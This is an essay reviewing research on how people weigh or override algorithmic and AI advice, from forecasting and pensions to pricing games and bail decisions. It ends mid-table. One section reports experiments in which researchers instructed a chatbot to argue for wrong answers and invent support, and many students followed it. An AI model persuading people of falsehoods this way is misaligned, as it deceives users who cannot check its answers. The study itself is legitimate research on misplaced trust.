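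People's stated preferences for human or algorithmic advice may not predict how they use it. In experiments reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how far the advice moved their forecasts. How the advice compared with their initial beliefs, including how far it was from them, mattered more. However, a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to accept it, but had no clear preference when they only judged it as bystanders. Surveys of people's opinions of AI advice could therefore miss a reluctance that appears only when they have to act on it.

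Attitudes have also changed. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, the average difference was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. The studies they combined had all appeared by 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who use a chatbot every day. Results also varied widely between studies. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the result of a new study could fall anywhere from −1.20, a very strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI, so the average is of little use for predicting how people will respond to any particular system.

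### Reactions to an identical track record

In the MBA experiment, the model and the participants made different errors, so part of the difference in trust could have come from the particular mistakes people saw. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the same track records. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from 810, after dropping the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records, each with eight outcomes marked as successes or failures, and decided after each record whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group believed the records came from AI models predicting share prices, another from human forecasters doing the same, and a third from rolls of dice.

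Each record was paired with its mirror image, so a record of six successes and two failures had a partner with two successes and six failures. People counted on a success more often after the better record in each pair than after the worse one. The difference was 61 percentage points when they thought the forecaster was human, 56 points for AI and 30 points for dice. The gap between human and AI was unclear in a simple comparison of the groups but statistically significant in a regression that used every decision.

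In the regression, participants were slightly less willing to count on a human's next prediction than on an AI's after records with mostly failures. This is evidence against a general tendency to infer more from a machine's failures than from a person's. However, participants bet on what would happen next and did not have to choose between the AI and a person, so people could still be quicker to abandon a machine when they have an alternative.

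Herold and colleagues tested this indirectly in a second stage. They arranged the outcomes so that a randomly chosen half of participants tended to do well and the other half badly, then told participants how many of their 24 bets had been right. Participants then chose an AI or a human forecaster for a final round. Among those who had been betting on AI, 65% stayed with it after good results and 47% after bad ones. Among those who had been betting on humans, 25% stayed after good results and 12% after bad ones. The drops of 18 and 13 points were too close to show that bad results put people off AI more than off humans. Most people who had seen only human forecasters switched to AI whatever their results.

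### Chatbots that are consistently wrong

Unlike a formula, which produces a number, a chatbot can also produce arguments for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people learn to discount a chatbot that keeps giving them bad advice.

In the first three experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. The questions were so hard that the students did no better than chance. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. These conversations averaged just over a minute in the first experiment. The adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. The students knew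 only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the chatbot a track record. For some students it argued for the right answer every time, for others half of the time, and for others never. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student's first answer. The table gives the share of students who then switched to the chatbot's answer:

| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each question | Chatbot had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
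|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversations only (203 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, conversations only (203 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had answered with little confidence. The chatbot was right about half of the time, so following it was not always a mistake, and the researchers calculated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance. The third experiment was a stricter test because everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. It used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%.

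Students who were given the correct answers as feedback relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them four times. Students without feedback followed the bad chatbot about as often as the good one. Among these students, the third experiment found a 10-point gap in the bad one's favour, but this could be chance. That experiment is better evidence for the effect of feedback because it randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, while the first two ran at different times.

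In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the chatbot that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right, but this suspicion did not visibly affect their final decisions. They were also harder to persuade of false answers than of true ones during the first four conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of.

Some of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. The third experiment also gave 217 students a one-line hint from an AI, with no argument. On the last question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. With feedback, 6% followed a hint from a source that had always been wrong, while 21% followed a chatbot with the same record. The chatbot's arguments seem to have persuaded some students despite their confidence and its bad record.

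In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked to either a newer chatbot or another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. All of them learned the correct answers. Overall, people agreed in the end with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65%. The chatbot was already more persuasive on the first question, when 83% of people who disagreed with it switched to its answer, compared with 50% for the human. By the last question, 90% switched for a chatbot that had always been right and 55% for one that had been wrong half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

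A mixed record led to a drop of 35 percentage points for the chatbot and only 6 for the human, which resembles the asymmetry that Dietvorst and colleagues found. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was human. Nearly everyone who talked to the chatbot recognised it as AI, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought their adviser was AI.

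In both the 2015 and 2026 experiments, trust in the machine started high and fell when people saw it fail. Losing trust hurt the 2015 participants because the model was better than they were, but it protected the 2026 participants because the chatbot was misleading them. Whether people benefit from trusting a machine less after its mistakes depends on how good it is compared with the alternative, which they may not be able to judge from four or fifteen examples.

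Jones and colleagues told their chatbots to deceive, so their results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. But the results suggest that users who never learn the right answer have little protection if their chatbot is wrong.

### Going part of the way towards AI advice

Many decisions have no single right answer, and people can adopt as much of a recommendation as they like. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the division. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

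Half of the participants, chosen at random, received an aggressive recommendation, and the other half received a cautious one. For example, the aggressive version put 30% of the money into one very risky product, and the cautious version put in 5%. The two groups' portfolios would have been similar on average if people had ignored the advice, and would have differed by as much as the recommendations did if people had followed it completely. The actual difference was 37% of the difference between the recommendations, with a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. If the effect were the same for every product, the gap for the risky product would be about 9 percentage points instead of 25.

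Most people followed the advice only in part. After seeing it, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half of the suggested change on average. A short explanation of the reasoning made no clear difference.

Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. After making their decisions, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, though this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong about this changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but moved less toward the advice. They might have ignored the AI because they thought their own portfolios were better, or come to think so afterwards to justify ignoring it.

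Whether people should have followed the advice more closely is less clear. The recommendations changed how much risk people took, but the two groups' final portfolios did not differ detectably in return for the risk. A cautious saver who rejected most of the aggressive plan may have been keeping to the level of risk she preferred. Choi and colleagues also had no group with a human adviser, so the 37% isn't evidence of algorithm aversion or appreciation. They ran the experiment in spring 2024 with models that are now old. Employees might give more weight to a current system, particularly if they already use it for other things.

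### From short tasks to daily work

Unlike most of these participants, a professional who overrides a system at work may have information that the system lacks. Dietvorst and his co-authors gave people and the model the same data, which made the comparison fair but removed one of the best reasons to override. Their participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once. They could not replace only the predictions that looked wrong, or adjust a forecast slightly, as many people do with forecasting software. These experiments therefore don't show how often professionals beat the algorithm when they choose which recommendations to override.

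Professionals also have much longer to learn. A radiologist who uses the same software for three years may discover which kinds of scan it misreads and come to override it mainly on those. She may also grow used to it being right and stop checking. Neither change has time to develop over 15 predictions or five short conversations. Participants in several of the experiments were told the correct answer seconds after giving their own, while a professional may wait months for it or never receive it. The students who got no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were closer to that situation, but they discussed only five questions with the chatbot.

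The stakes and setting also matter. A participant who relies on her own judgement in an online task risks a few cents or dollars and answers to nobody. At work she may have to justify an override to a manager, and control or a good reputation can matter more to her. The 70 security professionals in Logg's study are a partial exception, but they answered four questions in an online survey for a chance to win an iPad, without the tools or colleagues they would have at work.

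Only 21 of the 440 results in *Descriptive Statistics* came from field settings, and only 52 came from studies that gave people a material incentive to answer truthfully or well. *Not all AI is created equal* concludes that the effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but neither a field setting nor an incentive made a clear difference by itself. The average for field settings was −0.25, but with so few results the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.55, a substantial preference for humans, to roughly zero.

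## Experiments on what people want besides average accuracy

People sometimes override a system they believe is more accurate than they are, which would make no sense if they only wanted the smallest average error. Researchers have therefore tested what else they might want, such as to get an answer exactly right or to look good to someone watching.

### Targets and near-perfect answers

Berkeley Dietvorst, who led the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, proposed in *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016) that people use their existing forecasting method by default, usually their own judgement, and decide separately whether to adopt the alternative. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, he found that they ask whether the algorithm will meet a performance target, when they should ask whether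 it will do better than they would. In one study, participants kept to human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would beat their own, because they had learned that it usually fell short of their goal.

Suppose a shop manager wants forecasts within 5% of actual sales. The software is usually off by 8% and she is usually off by 12%. If she rejects the software for missing her target, but doesn't hold her own forecasts to the same standard, she ends up further from the target. Dietvorst gives the example of a self-driving car, which people may refuse because it drives imperfectly, even if it drives better than they do.

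Overriding software that is more accurate on average is a mistake if a smaller error is always better. But if a manager earns a bonus only for forecasts within 5%, she will never earn it with software that is off by 8% every time. Her own forecasts are worse on average but may earn her the bonus now and then.

In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people often choose the forecasting method that seems most likely to give a near-perfect answer (*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, 2020). They attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before.

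Take an algorithm whose forecasts are always off by 6, and a person whose own forecasts are off by 1 half of the time and by 14 the other half. Her average error is 7.5, so the algorithm is more accurate. But suppose an error bothers her in proportion to its square root:

algorithm: √6 ≈ 2.45

own forecast: (√1 + √14) / 2 ≈ 2.37

Her own forecasts bother her slightly less on average, so she may prefer them while knowing that they are less accurate.

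Dietvorst generalises this in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (2025), using a penalty of e^α for an error of size e. With α = 1, an error of 14 is 14 times as bad as an error of 1, and the person in the example should use the algorithm. She prefers her own forecasts when α is below about 0.6, for example when the penalty is the square root of the error (α = 0.5). As α approaches 0, all errors become equally bad and only exact answers count. Many statistical models minimise squared error (α = 2), which makes an error of 14 count 196 times as much as an error of 1. Their builders may therefore have worked hard to avoid large errors that users hardly distinguish from medium ones.

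The theory implies that people will turn away from algorithms when outcomes are hardest to predict, because even the best possible algorithm will then rarely be exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti found that participants did choose their own predictions more often as uncertainty grew, even though the algorithm always followed the best available strategy. Chicago Booth reports that they did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

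In an experiment from the 2025 paper, about 500 people practised predicting the output of a "number machine", which combined three inputs and then randomly added or subtracted 1. For one group, the model's predictions left out the random part and were always off by 1. For the other, they included a guess at the random part, so they were exactly right half of the time and off by 2 the other half. Both models had the same average error and would earn participants the same amount on average. People's own forecasts were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 participants did better than the model. Participants chose whether to use the model or their own forecasts in a paid round. The model was used by 51% of the group whose model was sometimes exact, but only 36% of the group whose model was always off by 1.

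Another experiment in the paper is weaker evidence, although its result looks more dramatic. Of 502 participants, 87% chose a model that was right more often over one that would have earned them more (about $1.07 per forecast against $1.01). The bonus penalised squared error, but the model they chose had the smaller average error (2.3 against 3.2), so someone with α = 1 would also have chosen it. The result shows only that people don't judge models by squared error.

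Few people care only about exact answers. When participants chose between a model that was always off by 1 and one that was exactly right in two of ten trials but off by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% chose the first.

Some evidence suggests that the preference for being exactly right does not come from confusion. In one experiment, participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5, and 68% predicted about 5 for the next flower. In two similar experiments, people who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common outcome. Someone who predicts a football score for fun makes no mistake by preferring a good chance of being exactly right to a smaller expected error.

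The same preference is harder to defend in a manager who orders stock. Over ten orders, the forecaster in the example above would be wrong by 75 units in total and the algorithm by 60, and the firm pays for the difference. She may also prefer her own forecasts because she is mistaken about her chance of a near-perfect one. Participants facing the number machine were right to think that only their own forecasts could be exact, because the other model never was. But in the 2015 experiment on MBA students, the model had a smaller average error and a better chance of a near-perfect answer.

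### Keeping the final say

People may also reject a system because using it means giving up control. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, compared the appeal of control with that of better results. In their first experiment, British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income with either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers randomly assigned each option an expected return of 3% or 21%, and randomly determined whether it left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

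A second experiment gave people a real £1 to invest. A third described a dating service in which the algorithm or the human picked a match with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table gives the average preference score depending on what the algorithm offered:

| Experiment | Worse result | Better result | No final say | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment (211 people) | 2.57 | 4.97 | 3.49 | 3.99 |
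| Real £1 investment (210 people) | 3.07 | 5.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Imagined dating service (210 people) | 2.89 | 4.19 | 2.66 | 4.36 |

Control mattered little for investments, but it mattered more than accuracy for dates. This comparison depends partly on the numbers the researchers picked, since the higher return (21%) was seven times the lower one (3%), while the higher accuracy (95%) was only about 1.3 times the lower one (75%). If the returns had been 9% and 10%, control might have mattered more than profit. Participants with the final say over the real investment also had little to control, because they could only invest their £1 or keep it.

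In the dating experiment, people wanted the final say over a human matchmaker's choice as much as over an algorithm's. Someone who rejects an automatic matching service may therefore be objecting to having no final say, in which case they would also reject a human matchmaker who worked the same way.

Having the final say can also improve the result. Suppose 75 of a service's 100 matches are good, and a user can spot and refuse 21 of the 25 bad ones without refusing any good ones. Then 75 of her remaining 79 dates will be good matches, or about 95%, the same as the better service without a veto. If she can't tell which matches are bad, insisting on a veto lowers the accuracy of her matches by 20 percentage points. Her choice is a mistake if she wrongly believes she can tell, but a preference if she knows she can't and still wants to choose whom she meets. Matching accuracy doesn't measure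 that preference. The dating experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody received a match to accept or refuse.

### Looking dependent on a machine

People who follow a machine's advice may worry about what others will think of them. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested whether this worry makes people reject good advice when nothing else is at stake.

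Almog recruited 220 US residents online to identify 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each answer, participants saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. One randomly selected round paid $5 if the final answer was correct. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won. Half of the participants knew in advance that Almog would also use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

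When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who expected no review switched 79% of the time, and those who expected one switched about 7 percentage points less often. Final accuracy was 78.2% for those who expected the review and 80.9% for the others. Both groups' first answers were about equally accurate and took about the same time, so the difference seems to come from how they treated the advice. Over all 50 rounds, switching fell by 4.5 percentage points and accuracy by 2.7, so people lost roughly six correct answers for every ten extra recommendations they rejected. Even the participants who expected no review would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation, so image concerns explain only part of the under-reliance.

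An exploratory analysis suggests that the effect came mainly from participants who were not white, while white participants showed no visible response. Participants who were not white made up less than two-fifths of an already small sample, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

Turning down the advice lowered participants' chance of winning $5 by 2.7 percentage points, an average loss of about 14 cents. Some people might gladly pay that to avoid looking lazy in front of a stranger. More of those expecting the review said they felt uncomfortable about the decision (42, against 27 in the other group), so they had something to gain by reducing the discomfort, and overriding the advice may have been a reasonable trade.

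Participants may also have misjudged what the caller would think. The instructions gave no hint that using the AI was bad, and someone who knew it was 85% accurate might have been more impressed by a participant who used it well. Trading accuracy for image also looks worse when it harms someone else, as when a doctor puts a patient at risk by rejecting a correct diagnosis to look independent. But a real workplace may reward people who seem not to need the machine, and an employee who overrides it for that reason may be right about her own interests even though her employer loses accuracy.

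### Agreeing with an adviser's reasons

Some questions have no correct answer, so advice on them can't be scored for accuracy. A parent who asks a chatbot whether to take a promotion or keep more time for her children, for example, may still have views about how an adviser should reason.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For a parent whose answers put caring for others above achievement, one adviser would recommend keeping her family time over taking a promotion, because being present is a way of caring for her children. A second would also recommend the family time, but because it leaves her free for a bigger job offer later. A third would recommend the promotion because the money will help her care for her children.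 The first matches both her decision and her reasons, the second only her decision, and the third only her reasons.

When people chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. This may be because people want advice to show them an alternative, provided that it starts from what they care about. If so, they may often reject such an adviser's recommendations and still find the adviser useful, and a high rate of overrides would not be evidence that the adviser had failed.

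A weakness in the design allows a more mundane explanation. Park and colleagues inferred each person's decision from her general values instead of asking what she would do. Someone who usually puts kindness first may still think this promotion is worth taking, in which case the advice that supposedly contradicted her decision matched it.

The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say. The adviser that matched on both counts gained about 13 percentage points relative to the one that shared only reasons, and participants didn't clearly favor any of the three. They became less willing to use any of them as the AI's role grew. They declined all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message, and 38% about who should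 act for them. The questions about consulting and acting concerned the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%.

Rejecting an adviser for its reasons could be sensible even for someone who cares only about good decisions. An adviser that recommends family time for career reasons may give bad advice later, when career and family conflict. But stated reasons are a poor guide if a chatbot can produce agreeable ones for any conclusion, and the researchers' own materials included such reasons for both sides of every dilemma. A user who trusts advice because its reasons sound like her own could then accept a recommendation she would otherwise have rightly rejected.

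### Adopting a pricing algorithm and then undercutting it

People may accept an algorithm in general but override it once they start using it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* with 300 participants who played sellers in pairs. Each seller set a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if the price was at most 4. If both sellers charged 4, they split the customers and earned 120 each. If one charged 3 and the other charged 4, the cheaper seller sold to all 60 customers and earned 180.

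After every round there was a 95% chance of another, so sellers had to think about retaliation. The algorithm had learned in simulations to charge 4 as long as the other seller did. If the other seller undercut it, it charged 1 until both had charged 1 in the same round, and then went back to 4. Undercutting it therefore earned at most 210 over two rounds (180, then up to 30), while leaving the price at 4 would have earned 240. Participants had practised against the algorithm and knew its past results.

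One group of sellers had no algorithm. A second group could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game. A third could adopt it as an adviser and override its price in any round. On average over five games, 53% of sellers adopted the algorithm when they had to hand over control, and 82% did when they could override it. Adoption fell over time in both groups.

A seller could prefer advice she can ignore even if she has no interest in control for its own sake. She loses nothing by receiving it, and she can use it to work out what a competitor with the same algorithm is likely to charge.

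Many sellers who adopted the adviser did not follow it for long. In the last game, the average market price was about 3.1 with no algorithm, 2.7 where sellers could hand over control, and 2.2 where they could override the advice. In at least 62% of the markets where overriding was possible, both sellers had adopted the adviser. If they had all followed it, the price in those markets would have stayed at 4, and that group's average would have been at least 2.5 even if the price in every other market had been zero. Normann and colleagues attribute the low prices to repeated overrides and undercutting. Sellers also tended to follow the advice to cut prices after someone deviated, but did not learn to follow the advice to raise them back to 4.

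These overrides were collectively a mistake in terms of the sellers' profits, since sellers with no algorithm ended up with higher prices. It is less clear whether an individual seller was wrong to override. The advice was good if the other seller followed the same algorithm, but that seller could override it too. Sellers in the third group were also bad at guessing whether the other seller had adopted the algorithm, putting the chance at 59% on average when this was true and 46% when it wasn't. A seller who charges 4 when a rival charges 3 loses every customer, so one who expects to be undercut may reasonably cut her price first. Customers benefit from the lower prices, and the law may forbid the high ones in a real market, so some managers might have good reason to override a profitable recommendation. However, this experiment used neutral instructions and didn't test for such concerns.

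### Averaging when a case needs an adjustment

People can also have useful private information and still override the algorithm badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this naive advice weighting.

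Suppose a baker always averages her own forecast with the software's. On an ordinary day, she expects to sell 100 loaves and the software correctly forecasts 140, so she bakes 120 and runs out. The next day, a street festival will bring in 60 extra customers, who will each buy one loaf. The software's data do not include the festival, so it forecasts 140 again. She adds 60 to her usual 100, averages the resulting 160 with the software's 140, and bakes 150. The right number is 200, the software's 140 plus the 60 extra loaves.

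She changed the software's forecast by 20 loaves when she should have left it alone, and by only 10 when she should have changed it by 60. No other fixed weight would have worked on the second day, because a weighted average of 140 and 160 can't reach 200. She needed to start from the software's forecast and add the effect of the festival.

Balakrishnan and her co-authors tested this in an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They relied on the algorithm too much when their private information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. A person's average weight of advice could therefore look sensible even though she relied on the algorithm by the wrong amount in both kinds of case.

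Using a constant weight is the clearest mistake people make in these experiments, because it serves no obvious purpose for the user. It gives her no more control than a well-judged adjustment would. But averaging is a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know what the algorithm has already taken into account. The software's 140 might already include the festival, in which case adding 60 would count it twice.

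A second experiment partly supports this more forgiving explanation. Telling participants which information the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used that information. For example, a baker who knows that the software uses the weather but not the events calendar can add 60 loaves for the festival and has no need to adjust for rain. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction using only their private information, which reduced the error by 34%. That further gain suggests that some people average out of habit as well as caution.

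## Records of overrides in courts, hiring and child protection

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could check every answer. Records of professionals' decisions at work usually lack the counterfactual outcome.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a recommendation and a risk score based on facts such as age and past arrests. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants. The judge also releases 80, but she detains ten people the algorithm would have released and releases ten it would have detained. Police arrest three of the ten she released for new crimes before their trials. Her overrides reduced arrests if more than three of the ten people she detained would have been arrested again had they been released, and increased arrests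 if fewer would have been. Nobody knows how many would have been, because those ten were in jail.

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this the selective label problem (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). It also affects hiring, since a firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have worked out. Researchers have to evaluate a decision system using data collected under that same system (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). The judge can't learn the answer from experience either. A court can hardly run the kind of experiment a shop can, randomly blocking some overrides to see what happens, because that would mean jailing people at random.

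The judge may have detained one of the ten people because he had threatened a witness, which the score does not take into account. If she had good reasons like this, the ten were more dangerous than their scores suggest. Assuming that they would have behaved like released people with the same scores rules out such private information, so it makes a judge who had good reasons look worse than she is.

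Overrides can also serve aims other than accurate prediction. A judge who gives a low-risk burglar a long sentence may have judged his risk correctly but want to punish him or deter others. Bail is easier to study because the law in some places allows judges to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

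Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, which was about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

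The judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The report included facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless. The law required the judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) to a minimum.

A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 90% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 90% with the lowest risk scores. If she differs from the algorithm only in strictness, the defendants she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those released under the policy.

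The policy would release some people the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They used the fact that judges worked in shifts, so a defendant's judge depended on when he was arrested. Judges on comparable shifts therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others.

The researchers first took all defendants at or below a given risk score, such as those the algorithm recommended for release. One judge might release 80% of this group and another 97%. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. For defendants recommended for release, the estimate was 13.8%. They repeated this for other scores to cover the full range of judges' release rates. Finally, they estimated how many judges had a higher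 misconduct rate than a policy that released the same share of defendants by risk score, allowing for the fact that a judge with few cases can have a high or low rate by chance.

Without the shifts, the researchers could have considered only the extremes, in which either all the detained defendants would have behaved well if released or all would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

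With the shifts, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released people at the same rate, which amounts to about 300 more offences a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

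The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is more precise than the estimate that 69% did worse than chance. The first has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so it is very likely that at least three-quarters of judges did worse than the algorithm. The second has a margin of about 28 points, so the share who did worse than chance could be anywhere from a little over 40% to nearly all of them.

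The estimates also suggest that the defendants judges jailed were less likely to commit misconduct than the ones they released, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13 of every 100 defendants. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 of every 100 would have committed misconduct. The 17 of every 100 who were jailed would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases, a rate of 9%. But the 14.7 could easily be off by 2 in either direction, so the jailed defendants may have been somewhat riskier than the released ones.

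Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, and found that 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. To check whether judges were favouring certain defendants for reasons the law does not allow, they also looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse. Judges' performance was also fairly stable over time. Among 54 judges with enough cases, the correlation between results in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

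The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also more likely than other judges to be fairer than it. The researchers measured fairness by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm.

### What separates the better judges

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and her co-authors roughly divided the 62 judges into two groups. They counted a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm, so even a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would be in that group.

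The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those data. The two models' decisions were almost equally good, but the better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, and that the difference in their results came from whatever else they considered.

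Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to imitate bail judges reduced crime more than the judges did. A model that imitates someone's usual habits leaves out her inconsistencies, so it can outperform her if those inconsistencies are mostly noise.

Some of the extra information is in the written reports. The worse judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning sign noted by court staff, although these facts predicted misconduct.

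The groups also set different conditions for release. The worse judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money, which means guessing what the defendant can afford. The better judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol, such as treatment. If treatment helps people stay out of trouble, some of the better judges' success may come from changing how defendants behave rather than predicting it.

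The worse judges also seemed to react more to vivid but irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next, unrelated defendant. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the worse judges' release rate at its lowest two shifts after the event, about 12 points below normal. However, each group's average has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

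The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges. The better ones said they gave less weight to demographic facts such as race, and more to mental health, drug problems and money. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict whether a judge was in the better group, but judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. That result was barely statistically significant, and with eight traits tested, there was about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result even if none of the traits mattered.

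The evidence that judges differ in skill is much stronger than the evidence about why they differ. Angelova and colleagues call the latter "suggestive" in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, which seems right. Several findings point to private information, but most are imprecise, and they all depend on the rough division of judges into two groups.

### A randomised trial, and what override rates measure

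A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, dealt with the missing outcomes differently. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail, and release on a signed promise.

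The researchers considered two kinds of error: releasing someone on a promise who then commits misconduct, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind can be observed, but the researchers can calculate the change in the second without knowing how many such errors there were. Suppose 75 in every 100 defendants would behave well if released on a promise. Because the groups are random, this number should be about the same with and without the recommendation. If the judge releases 58 of the 75 on a promise without the recommendation and 60 with it, needless cash bail falls from 17 to 15. The fall would also be 2 if the true number were 70 or 80.

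Showing the recommendation made no clear difference to the judge's error rate. Following it in every case would probably have led to worse decisions, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have behaved well.

This study and the study of the 62 judges made different comparisons, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in only 25% when deciding alone. Ben-Michael and his co-authors compared the judge with the recommendations as they stood, so the algorithm did badly partly because it was harsh. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. In that case, a judge who overrides it to be more lenient may do good.

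The two courts had similar patterns of overriding:

| Court | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
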